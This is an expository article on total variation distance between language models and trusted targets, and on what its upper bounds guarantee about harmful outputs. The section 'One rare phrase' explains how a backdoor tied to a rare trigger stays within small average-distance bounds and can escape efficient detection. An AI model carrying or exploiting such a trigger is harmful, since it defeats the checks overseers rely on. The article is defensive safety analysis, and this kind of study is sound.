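# Total variation distance between a learned model and its target distribution: what upper bounds can and cannot guarantee

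## What does total variation distance measure?

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Probabilists use TV to work out how many shuffles it takes to randomise a deck of cards, and statisticians use it to find how well any test could tell two hypotheses apart. Machine learning researchers use it to compare a learned model with a target distribution, which may be the source of the training data, another model that the learner imitates, or a policy that people already trust.

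An upper bound on total variation distance is attractive for safety work because, if a model's distance from a trusted system is at most 0.01, no kind of output can be more than one percentage point more likely from the model than from the trusted system. The value of this guarantee depends on the harm in question, on what anyone can observe about the trusted system, and on whether the 0.01 was proved or measured.

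### A language model as a distribution

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. This is the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token from it and appends the token to the text, and the model then computes a new next-token distribution for the longer text. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

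Q(x₁x₂…xₙ | prompt) = Q(x₁ | prompt) × Q(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × Q(xₙ | prompt, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A next-token predictor is therefore also a distribution over complete outputs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) defines a language model this way, saying it "is simply a probability distribution" over sequences of tokens. Conversely, anyone who has the probability of every complete text can recover each next-token distribution by division.

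The two descriptions contain the same information, but one can be enormously harder to compute than the other. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily generate such texts by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that has to write the number first must then factor it, and beyond some size it will fail. TV compares only the probabilities of finished outputs, so it does not measure how much computation is needed to produce them.

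### Four definitions and one example

Suppose two systems answer a yes-or-no question with two tokens, first "Yes" or "No", then "certainly" or "probably". The target, P, begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6. It continues with "certainly" with probability 0.5 after "Yes" and 0.25 after "No". The learned model, Q, begins with "Yes" with probability 0.5. It continues with "certainly" with probability 0.7 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No". For each system, the probability of each of the four possible outputs is the product of its two token probabilities.

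| Output | Target P | Model Q | Q − P | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, certainly | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| Yes, probably | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| No, certainly | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.10 |
| No, probably | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

TV is the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A, where an event is any set of outputs. The four outputs here make sixteen events. The gap is largest for the set of all outputs that are more probable under Q than under P, which here are the two answers that contain "certainly". Their total probability is 0.60 under Q and 0.40 under P, so TV is 0.20. The largest gap for a single output is 0.15. The gap for the first token alone is 0.10, since "Yes" has probability 0.6 under P and 0.5 under Q.

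TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q over all outputs, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. In the example, that is ½ × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20. Both distributions add up to 1, so any excess Q has on some outputs is matched by an equal shortfall on others, and taking half avoids counting the same discrepancy twice. Some papers leave out the half, so their distance runs from 0 to 2. Nobody can compute this sum for real models. The Qwen model family, for example, has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ outputs of a hundred tokens.

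**The smallest probability of disagreement.** A coupling is a way of drawing an output from P and an output from Q jointly, so that each draw on its own still follows its own distribution. Total variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two outputs differ. Independent draws are one coupling, but a poor one for measuring this distance. In the example, they differ 75% of the time, but two independent draws from P itself would differ 72% of the time. Comparing two systems' answers side by side therefore reveals little about the distance between them.

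The best coupling makes the two draws agree as often as possible. The column of smaller values adds up to 0.80, the overlap of the two distributions. With probability 0.80, the coupling draws one output in proportion to that column and uses it for both systems. With the remaining probability 0.20, it draws P's output from the "probably" answers, where P has excess probability, and Q's output from the "certainly" answers, where Q does. Each system keeps its correct probabilities, and the two outputs differ exactly 20% of the time. No coupling can do better, because if an event is more likely under one distribution than the other, the draws must differ at least as often as the gap between the event's two probabilities. The probability that the draws differ under any coupling is therefore an upper bound on TV, and proofs often use this fact.

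**The best distinguisher's error.** A distinguisher is a test that takes an output and guesses which of two distributions produced it. If a fair coin chooses between P and Q, random guessing is wrong half the time, while the best possible test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 0.40 here. That test guesses Q if the answer contains "certainly" and P otherwise. It is wrong on the 40% of P's outputs that contain "certainly" and the 40% of Q's outputs that contain "probably".

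Two systems that are hard to tell apart in one exchange can be easy to tell apart over a week of use. The 40% error rate applies to a single output. With a hundred independent answers from the same source, the test can count how many contain "certainly" and compare the count with 50. The count averages 40 under P and 60 under Q, so the error rate drops to about 2%.

The formula also assumes a distinguisher with no limits. Cao and Vempala study distinguishers that must stay under a given size and that see only a prefix and the next *k* tokens. They score each one by its advantage, which is how much more often it returns "1" on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. The prefixes come from real texts and only the continuations come from the model, so the advantage can somewhat exceed the total variation distance between whole outputs. It can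 never exceed twice that distance, so a small TV keeps every such distinguisher's advantage small. Passing all of these limited tests is a weaker standard than closeness in TV, because the advantages can be small even when TV is large. For example, suppose each text is 1,000 coin-flip tokens, but the last token always repeats the first in the target and is a fresh coin flip in the model. Half of the model's texts break the rule and none of the target's do, so TV is 0.5. Yet a distinguisher with a one-token window can detect the difference at only one position in a thousand, so its averaged advantage is 0.0005.

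### Symmetry, the triangle inequality and the choice of prompt

All four definitions treat P and Q alike, so TV is symmetric: the distance from model to target equals the distance from target to model. It also obeys the triangle inequality,

TV(P, R) ≤ TV(P, Q) + TV(Q, R),

which lets people chain results together. If a base model is within 0.05 of a trusted policy and a fine-tuned model is within 0.02 of the base model, then the fine-tuned model is within 0.07 of the policy, with no need to compare the two directly.

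KL divergence, the expected log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, has neither property, though training pipelines control it more often than TV. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use a two-outcome example to prove that it violates the triangle inequality. In the example, a trusted policy never takes some action, while an imitation of it and a newly trained policy each take that action 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the imitation is zero for the new policy and about 0.01 for the trusted policy, but the new policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. The TV between the new policy and the trusted policy is 0.01.

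The distance depends on the prompt because the output distribution does. A model can match its target exactly on one prompt and share no outputs with it on another. A single figure for a model therefore combines the distances for different prompts, and the method of combining them matters. For example, the average TV over a collection of prompts can be 0.01 even if the TV is 1 on one prompt in every hundred. Cao and Vempala define advantage as an average over prefixes from the training distribution. Cohen and colleagues, who are concerned with catastrophic actions, take the maximum over everything the agent might observe.

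### What can anyone observe about the target?

Calculating the distance directly from its definitions requires knowing both distributions. In practice, the target may be almost entirely unknown, and the claims we can support about the distance depend on which parts of the target are unknown.

A target with an exact mathematical definition can be easy to work with, such as a uniform distribution over a list of answers, but many definitions fix probabilities only relative to one another. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) works with the ideal policy of a reinforcement-learning objective, meaning the policy that best balances reward against departure from a starting model. The exact probability of any output under that policy depends on a normalising constant that nobody can compute. The method therefore trains towards a tractable stand-in, and a model's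 distance from the stand-in is not its distance from the ideal policy.

Another model that gives access to its log-probabilities is in some ways a better target than a formula. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) define this access as a query that takes any prefix and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. Adding *n* of these numbers, one for each token, gives the exact log-probability of an *n*-token output. In practice, they are concerned with software that serves identical weights but produces different distributions because of numerical shortcuts or the way it batches requests. The same effects add noise to the measurement. When repeated queries return slightly different probabilities, a model's estimated distance from itself stays above zero until enough repetitions average out the noise.

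Many commercial models return only text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the auditor samples a trusted reference endpoint and a suspect one, and sees only text from both. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor gets only text from the service but holds the advertised model's weights, and so can compute the probability of any returned text under that model. An honest provider may also choose its own temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution), token cutoffs and system prompt, usually without documenting them, so the honest target is a family of distributions. A large TV from one reference deployment might mean that the provider has swapped in a cheaper model, or only that it runs the right model at a different temperature.

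A data source known only through a fixed sample provides even less information. In Kalai and Vempala's model of pretraining, the learner builds a language model from *n* training documents drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The learner cannot look up the probability of a given document. If a sentence about what some named person had for lunch is missing from the sample, the source may give it zero probability or just a small one, and the sample is often not enough to tell which.

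The idealised trusted policy is the least accessible of all. In the formal model of Cohen and colleagues, trusted people take the first *k* actions, and a learner trains an imitation on that record. These people need only be reliable about avoiding certain bad outcomes. What they would do in a situation that has never arisen may be well defined, but nobody can query it. The imitation has to spread some probability over actions that the people would never take, because the record does not rule those actions out. Anyone with the weights of both the imitation and a newly trained model can estimate the distance between them from samples, with a stated margin of error, but this does not measure either model's distance from the people.

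### Bounds, confidence bounds and estimates

A paper or a safety case may report "a TV of 0.2" and mean any of four things.

A reported distance may be a proved upper bound, which the true distance cannot exceed under the stated assumptions. The auditing problem in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* is an example. A gateway sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute model R and the rest to the advertised model P, so it serves the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = ε(R − P). Every difference in the sum is scaled by ε, so TV(Q, P) = ε × TV(R, P), which is at most ε. If the operator can show that no more than 2% of requests go to the substitute, the distance is at most 0.02, even if R is a terrible model. This guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about routing.

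An upper confidence bound is calculated from samples and holds with a stated probability. When exact log-probabilities are available for both distributions, the estimator of Price and colleagues samples outputs from one of them, uses each output's two probabilities to compute a number between 0 and 1, and averages these numbers. With 738 independent outputs, the average is within 0.05 of the true TV at least 95% of the time, so an average of 0.20 gives an upper confidence bound of 0.25. Over many repetitions of the procedure, at most one in twenty would give a bound below the true TV. This guarantee requires independent samples, and it applies to later use only if the system has not changed since it was sampled.

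A point estimate, such as 0.20 reported without its margin, may be above or below the true distance. For example, if an evaluator draws only ten answers from each system in the yes-or-no example and compares how many contain "certainly", the two counts will be equal about 12% of the time. The estimated distance will then be zero, even though the true distance is 0.20.

Lower bounds are the easiest to find, because the difference in probability on any single event gives one. In the example, the first token alone shows that TV is at least 0.10. Most model testing works this way. An evaluation that finds a difference in behaviour shows that the distance is at least that large, subject to sampling error, but an evaluation that finds none does not rule out differences it was not designed to detect.

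A guarantee that a model is within a stated distance of its target requires an upper bound on that distance. The bound can be proved outright, or it can be an upper confidence bound, which has a known risk of error. A point estimate or a lower bound alone is consistent with any larger distance up to 1. Even a correct upper bound can be vacuous. For example, a derived bound of 1.7 holds for every pair of distributions. The available bounds also depend on the type of target. If the target is another model and researchers can query both, they can compute an upper confidence bound from samples alone. If the target is a trusted policy in a situation it has never faced, there are no samples, so any upper bound has to rest on assumptions about what the trusted people would have done.

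## What does a true bound say about harmful outputs?

Suppose a correct proof shows that a model's total variation distance from a trusted target is at most ε, with no sampling error or doubtful assumptions. The bound still supports much stronger conclusions about common failures than about rare ones. The simplest case is a single prompt, where P is the target's distribution over outputs and Q is the model's.

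### Events, scores and consequences

By the definition of TV, no event's probability can differ by more than ε between the two. For the set of harmful outputs, this means that

Q(harm) ≤ P(harm) + ε.

For example, if a trusted model gives dangerous advice in 3% of its answers to a medical question, a model within 0.01 of it in total variation distance gives such advice in 2% to 4% of its answers.

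The inequality holds for every event at once, so it covers harmful outputs even if nobody has defined them in advance or can recognise them. This is useful because some harms can be provably hard to detect from the output alone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give the examples of an image that secretly encodes a credit card number and a long program with a planted security hole. The programs with such a hole form an event even if nobody can list them, so if the target never writes one, a model within total variation distance 0.01 of the target writes one at most 1% of the time.

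Many evaluations produce a score instead of a verdict. If every score lies between a and b, the model's mean score is within (b − a)ε of the target's. We can prove this with the best coupling, which draws the two outputs jointly so that they differ with probability TV. Their scores are equal when the outputs agree and at most b − a apart when they differ. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on a safety training method for reasoning models, derives the same result by summing the differences in probability, which amount to moving a total probability of TV from some outputs to others.

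In the yes-or-no example, TV is 0.20, so if a grader awards between 0 and 10 points, the two systems' mean scores can differ by at most 2. A grader who gives 10 points to every answer with "certainly" and 0 to every answer with "probably" reaches that limit, with means of 6 for the model and 4 for the target. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) identifies the general worst case, in which probability moves from the lowest-scoring outcome to the highest-scoring one. The mean shifts by the full (b − a)ε as long as the lowest-scoring outcome has enough probability to move.

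A program may execute an output, a second model may summarise it, or a person may read it and act on it. None of these steps can increase the distance, a result called the data processing inequality. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (2022) gives a short proof. Any event after a processing step corresponds to the set of outputs that the step turns into that event. This set is itself an event, so its probability differs by at most ε between the two systems. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) proves the same for steps that involve randomness, provided the randomness is independent of the outputs.

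The event guarantee therefore also covers whatever the output causes. Suppose an agent's commands go straight to a server, and the total variation distance is at most 0.01. If the target's commands would delete the customer database in one run out of a thousand, the model's commands would do so in at most eleven out of a thousand.

Processing outputs can also bring two systems closer together. In the yes-or-no example, deleting the second word of every answer leaves only "Yes" and "No", and the distance drops from 0.20 to 0.10. An output filter that replaces a category of answers with one standard refusal works the same way, because it erases any differences within the category.

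However, the inequality assumes that both systems' outputs go through the same processing, and this is easy to get wrong. If engineers review the trusted system's code before running it but run the new model's code unreviewed, closeness between the two code distributions does not guarantee similar effects on the server.

### Rare harms get the least protection

The bound adds the same ε whatever the target's own rate of harm. For a common failure this is a small change, but for a rare one it can be larger than the original rate by orders of magnitude. With ε = 0.01:

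| Target's harm probability | Highest harm probability allowed for the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 10,001 |

In the last row, the target produces harmful outputs in one use per million, and the model may produce them in one use per hundred, about ten thousand times as often.

A better proof could not lower this ceiling, because some systems reach it. Suppose a system answers exactly as the target does with probability 1 − ε and otherwise always produces something harmful. Like the gateway that sends some requests to a substitute model, this system is a mixture, so its distance from the target is at most ε. Its harm probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.01000099, just below the ceiling of 0.010001, because it sometimes replaces an output that was already harmful. A system that instead moves probability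 ε from harmless outputs to harmful ones reaches the ceiling exactly.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general formula. Among all distributions within distance r of a given one, the highest possible mean loss is

r × (largest possible loss) + (1 − r) × (mean loss over the worst 1 − r share of the original outcomes).

Financial analysts call the mean in the second term conditional value-at-risk. If harm counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, and the target's harm rate is p, then for small p the worst 1 − r share contains all the harmful outcomes. Its mean loss is p/(1 − r), and the formula reduces to r + p. No general bound that uses only the distance and the target's harm rate can be tighter, so a tighter bound requires more information about the model.

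Cryptographers have the same problem. Their security proofs often replace a real scheme with a simulated one and argue that any attack that works on the real scheme also works on the simulated one. Bai, Langlois and colleagues, in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*, point out that the distance between the two must be smaller than the success probability of any attack the proof has to handle. If an attack succeeds once in a million attempts and the distance is 0.01, the attack might never succeed in the simulation, and the argument fails. For the same reason, a developer who wants to guarantee that a one-in-a-million harm becomes at most twice as likely needs a distance of at most one in a million.

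A limit on the density ratio protects against rare harms much better than a bound on total variation distance. Suppose the model assigns each output at most c times the probability the target assigns it. Summing over all harmful outputs, the model's total probability of harm is then at most c times the target's. For example, if c = 2 and the target's probability of harm is one in a million, the model's is at most two in a million.

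*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this kind of guarantee against copying. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular copyrighted work, and requires that no output be more than 2ᵏ times as probable under the first as under the second. The safe model would reproduce a long passage only by chance, so its probability of doing so is usually tiny, and remains tiny when multiplied by 2ᵏ for a modest k. The paper also studies a version that limits KL divergence instead. The bound then again includes an additive term, equal to the probability that the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is far from its average. For a rare enough event, this term can dominate the bound.

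Ranking two models by density ratio can give the opposite order from ranking them by TV. Suppose a target has a huge number of equally likely outputs, and a model draws uniformly from half of them. The TV is 0.5, but no output is more than twice as likely as under the target, so the probability of any harm at most doubles. The mixture with the always-harmful system is only 0.01 from its target in TV, yet it can multiply the probability of harm by ten thousand. The first model is therefore better if the main concern is rare disasters.

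Multiplicative guarantees have a drawback, usually refusals or requests for help. Kalai and colleagues combine k models, of which at least s are meant to be safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all k. After R rejections it returns nothing. An output that only one model would produce is therefore unlikely to be accepted. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, for every prompt and every definition of harm. However, the algorithm mostly abstains when the safe models' output distributions overlap very little, which may happen even if the models are harmless.

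The guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) relies on asking a human for help. The learner imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a set of plausible theories about how the demonstrator behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these theories assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. If the true theory is in the set, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that are unlikely under the demonstrator also have a bounded probability under the learner. In their toy example, a travel agency with fussy clients, the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

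### Many uses

A small probability per use can become a large one over a deployment. If the target produces a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶ per use, a model that matches it perfectly still has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of producing at least one in a million independent uses. A model at the ceiling of 0.010001 reaches the same chance after about a hundred uses, and produces about ten thousand harmful outputs over a million.

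The distance between the two systems' full records also grows with the number of uses. If the uses are independent, one can couple the outputs pair by pair so that all n pairs agree with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The distance between the records is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than nε. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.63 after 100 uses and above 0.99 after 460. To guarantee that the chance of any harm in a million uses is within one percentage point of the target's, ε would have to be at most about 10⁻⁸.

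Cryptographers allow for this by dividing the total distance they can tolerate by the number of uses. In the digital signature scheme that Bai and colleagues analyse, each signature uses many random draws from a table of rounded probabilities. The rounding error allowed per draw is the total tolerated distance divided by the number of draws across all the signatures an attacker might see. Each additional bit of precision halves the error, so a million-fold improvement takes only twenty more bits. Developers have no comparable setting that brings a language model a million times closer to its target.

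The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, for example because thousands of users paste in the same faulty document, the chance of at least one harm is lower, but the expected number of harms is unchanged, so there are more harms on average when any occur. Some harms arise only from a combination of outputs, such as individually harmless answers that together give instructions for a weapon. Kalai and colleagues exclude such harms from their guarantee, which covers one prompt at a time. A bound on single outputs covers them only through the much weaker bound on the whole record.

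### Average prompts and the worst prompt

Most practical bounds limit only the average distance over many prompts, and an average of ε is possible even when the two models disagree completely on a share ε of them. Price and colleagues use this situation to show how hard the distance can be to measure. In their construction, a random opening selects one of many blocks, and within each block the two models are either identical or have no output in common. The overall distance equals the share of blocks in which they disagree. The disagreement appears only at the last token of a hidden path, so an auditor needs many queries to find out whether a single block is affected.

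A bound on the average distance across prompts does not protect someone whose prompts all fall where the two models disagree. In practice, the distance can differ greatly between prompts. When Price and colleagues compared two programs serving the same model weights, the distance between their 500-token outputs ranged from 0.37 on a coding prompt to 0.59 on a request for a story.

The average also depends on who is asking. Suppose an evaluator averages over a test collection in which prompt x has frequency μ(x), and the model's real users send it with frequency ν(x). If no prompt is more than r times as common among users as in the collection, then

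Σ ν(x) TV(x) ≤ r × Σ μ(x) TV(x) ≤ rε.

This factor of r can occur. Suppose 1% of the test prompts are in Icelandic, and the model's distance from its target is 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others. The average distance is 0.01. If a company deploys the model and 60% of its customers' prompts are in Icelandic, the average distance on their prompts is 0.60. For a kind of prompt that never appears in the test collection, there is no finite r, and the average bound implies nothing about the distance on those prompts.

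Theorists often assume for convenience that this problem doesn't arise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which derives lower bounds on a model's error rate, assumes that training dialogues and prompts come from the same distribution. It acknowledges that this is unrealistic and that errors may be even more frequent when the assumption fails.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows that an average guarantee can fail when the prompt format changes. The guarantee concerns error rates rather than TV, but the failure is of the same kind. The system answers a question only when its confidence score passes a threshold, set to keep the risk of error below 0.10. When the prompts were rephrased in formal academic language, the risk was 0.078 and the guarantee held. When the prompts asked the model to reason step by step,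 the risk rose to 0.203, about twice the limit. Setting a new threshold with examples of the new format lowered the risk to 0.067. A few hundred labelled examples were enough, so the repair is easy if the developer knows that the prompts have changed.

### One rare phrase

The most troubling case is a model that matches its target except when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Suppose the phrase occurs in one in ten million ordinary prompts, and the model's response to it is always harmful while the target's never is. The average distance over ordinary prompts is then 10⁻⁷, which is 100,000 times smaller than a bound of 0.01. But for a user who includes the phrase in every prompt, the average distance is 1.

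Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study such behaviour as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and a function that answers each input with 0 or 1. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which it received. Since each function gives one fixed answer per input, the distance on any single input is either 0 or 1, and the average distance is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ. The game already requires the attacker to keep this average at or below ε, so meeting that bound is no evidence that there is no backdoor.

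Closeness does help the defender in another way. Because the altered function matches the original on nearly all inputs, a defender can use its answers on other random inputs to predict the original's answer on the suspicious one, then compare. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Realistic defenders have limited computing power, and under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute. The game also favours the defender by drawing the trigger at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely would find it too easy to hide a backdoor.

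A bound on the largest distance over all prompts rules out the rare trigger phrase. It also still holds if the users change, because if the distance is below ε on every prompt, its average over any mix of prompts is too. But such a bound is much harder to establish, since nobody can test every prompt. The multiplicative guarantee of Kalai and colleagues applies to each prompt separately and offers some defence against backdoors without such tests. With five models and s = 3, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in at least three of them to get around the guarantee.

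### Costs with no upper limit

The guarantee for mean scores depends on the limits a and b, but many costs have no natural upper limit. Suppose each harmful output from the mixture costs $10 billion. With ε = 0.01, the expected cost per use rises by $100 million. If each harmful output cost ten times as much, the increase would also be ten times as large, but the distance would stay the same. In the formula from *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the first term is the distance multiplied by the largest possible loss. If losses have no limit, that term is infinite for every distance above zero, so a tighter bound does not help.

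One way to handle an unbounded loss is to limit it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) does this in a safety theorem for language models that uses a TV bound. The proof assumes that the loss lies between −M and M, and the paper suggests clipping to enforce this, so that any loss above M counts as M. The score guarantee then applies with a range of 2M. The theorem is valid, but after clipping it applies to the clipped loss, which treats a harmful output with an original loss of 1,000M the same as one with a loss of M.

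The probability that costs exceed $1 billion, or any other threshold, still differs by at most ε between the model and the target. But a TV bound cannot limit how far above the threshold the costs may go. Heavy-tailed rewards, where a few rare outputs score extremely high, cause the same difficulty in training.

### A flawed target

The event guarantee also limits how much safer a model can be than its target, because the model's harm probability is at least P(harm) − ε. If the target produces harmful outputs 5% of the time, a model within total variation distance 0.01 of it produces them at least 4% of the time.

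*SPOT* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators safer by changing prompts, proves that reducing a model's expected unsafety below that of its reference model requires moving away from the reference. The method is therefore designed to move away only on prompts whose risk is above a chosen threshold.

*ThinkSafe* derives that when a developer discards every harmful response from a reference model and keeps the rest in their original proportions, the total variation distance between the filtered and original distributions equals the share discarded. If 5% of the responses were harmful, the distance is 0.05. A safety rule that required the new model to stay within 0.01 of the old one would therefore rule out this filter.

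The flaw may also appear only on certain prompts. Vyas and colleagues discuss a user who pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model was not trained on the text but will still print it, and so will a model that stays close to the safe model. They consider this acceptable for copyright, just as a word processor is not at fault for what users paste into it. The same behavior would be less acceptable if the text were a working computer virus.

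Comparing a model with several targets helps only if the targets have different flaws. The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues gives no protection on a prompt if all of its input models produce harmful outputs for it. They expect the algorithm to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) because some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers.

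## How is total variation bounded through other measures of difference?

All the guarantees above assume that ε is known. Nobody can compute the sum that defines TV for a real language model, and its absolute values prevent it from splitting into simpler pieces. Researchers therefore usually bound some other measure of difference and convert the result into a bound on TV.

Bounds on total variation usually start from KL divergence. Logarithms turn the product of a text's token probabilities into a sum, so the KL divergence between two distributions over long outputs is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. Developers also tend to control KL divergence already, since training on text minimises KL divergence plus an unknown constant (the entropy of the text source), and many reinforcement-learning pipelines penalise a model's KL divergence from the model it started as.

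### Pinsker's inequality

The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report it in bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. In the yes-or-no example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.125 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.133 nats.

Pinsker's inequality states that

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

TV is symmetric, so the inequality holds for KL in either direction, and one can use whichever is smaller. In the example, the bound is 0.250 and the true distance is 0.20.

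The proof starts with two outcomes. Suppose an event has probability p under P and q under Q. The KL divergence between these two-outcome distributions is

k(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p fixed, k is zero when q equals p, and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Because q(1 − q) is at most ¼, k grows at a rate of at least 4|q − p| as q moves away from p in either direction. The function 2(q − p)² also starts at zero and grows at a rate of exactly 4|q − p|, so k is always at least 2(q − p)². Rearranging gives |p − q| ≤ √(k/2).

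The two-outcome bound extends to any number of outcomes if we sort them into two groups, those more probable under P than under Q and the rest. P and Q assign the first group probabilities that differ by exactly TV. The KL divergence between the full distributions equals k, the divergence between the grouped distributions, plus a weighted average of the divergences within each group, which are never negative. So KL(P‖Q) ≥ k, and the two-outcome bound gives k ≥ 2TV².

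In the yes-or-no example, the two groups are the "probably" answers and the "certainly" answers. The "certainly" group has probability 0.4 under P and 0.6 under Q, so k is 0.081 and 2TV² is 0.080, which makes Pinsker's inequality almost exact for the two groups. The gap between 0.20 and 0.250 comes almost entirely from the merging, which discards the differences within each group. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) shows that any "balanced" distribution, meaning one that can be split into two groups of equal probability, has nearby distributions for which Pinsker's inequality is almost exact, so the inequality's constant cannot be improved in general.

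*f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) credits this form of Pinsker's inequality to Csiszár and Kullback, and to Kemperman, who proved it independently a little later. Pinsker's own results combine to give only TV ≤ √(102 × KL), which is vacuous once KL reaches about 0.01.

### Hellinger distance and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 when KL is above 2 nats. A second inequality avoids this by going through the Hellinger distance, H, whose square is

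H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

In this convention, H² runs from 0 to 1. Other papers, including *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), leave out the ½, so their H² runs from 0 to 2 and the constants in their inequalities differ. With the ½ included,

H² ≤ TV ≤ H√(2 − H²).

Both bounds follow from the overlap between the distributions. For any output x, P(x)Q(x) is the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. Over all outputs, the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV. The square root of P(x)Q(x) is at least the smaller probability, so Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) is at least 1 − TV, which gives the lower bound on TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV², which gives the upper bound.

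In the yes-or-no example, H² is 0.032, so TV lies between 0.032 and 0.250. This range is wide, but TV approaches zero exactly when H does. KL divergence can stay large even when TV is small.

One more step leads back to KL. The sum Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) is the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) over outputs drawn from P. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so this is at least e^(−KL(P‖Q)/2). Substituting this into the upper bound gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

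TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q))).

| KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| 10 | 2.236 | 0.99998 |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber bound up to a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats, where both give 0.89, and it is vacuous from 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite KL, but at 10 nats it is 0.99998, which guarantees only that the two distributions overlap by at least 0.00002. Theorists mostly use the Bretagnolle–Huber bound when any overlap is enough, for example to prove that no test can separate two hypotheses without some errors.

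Papers also use variants of the second inequality. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists a simpler but weaker form, 1 − ½e^(−KL), which is close to the original square-root form when KL is large but is never below one half. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) has e^(−1/e), about 0.69, in place of the ½. This lowers the bound at 2 nats from 0.932 to 0.906, but the resulting bound is weaker than the square-root form when KL is small.

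*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on training language models with delayed human feedback, bounds total variation by the smaller of Pinsker's bound and the simpler form. In simulations at three levels of KL divergence, the true distance never exceeded this bound, but when KL was small, the bound was about ten times the true distance.

The same paper averages its bound over the situations a model might face. A square root grows more and more slowly as its input increases, so the average of √(KL/2) is at most the square root of the average of KL/2. An average KL of 0.02 nats over prompts therefore guarantees an average TV of at most 0.1, though the distance can still be large on a few prompts.

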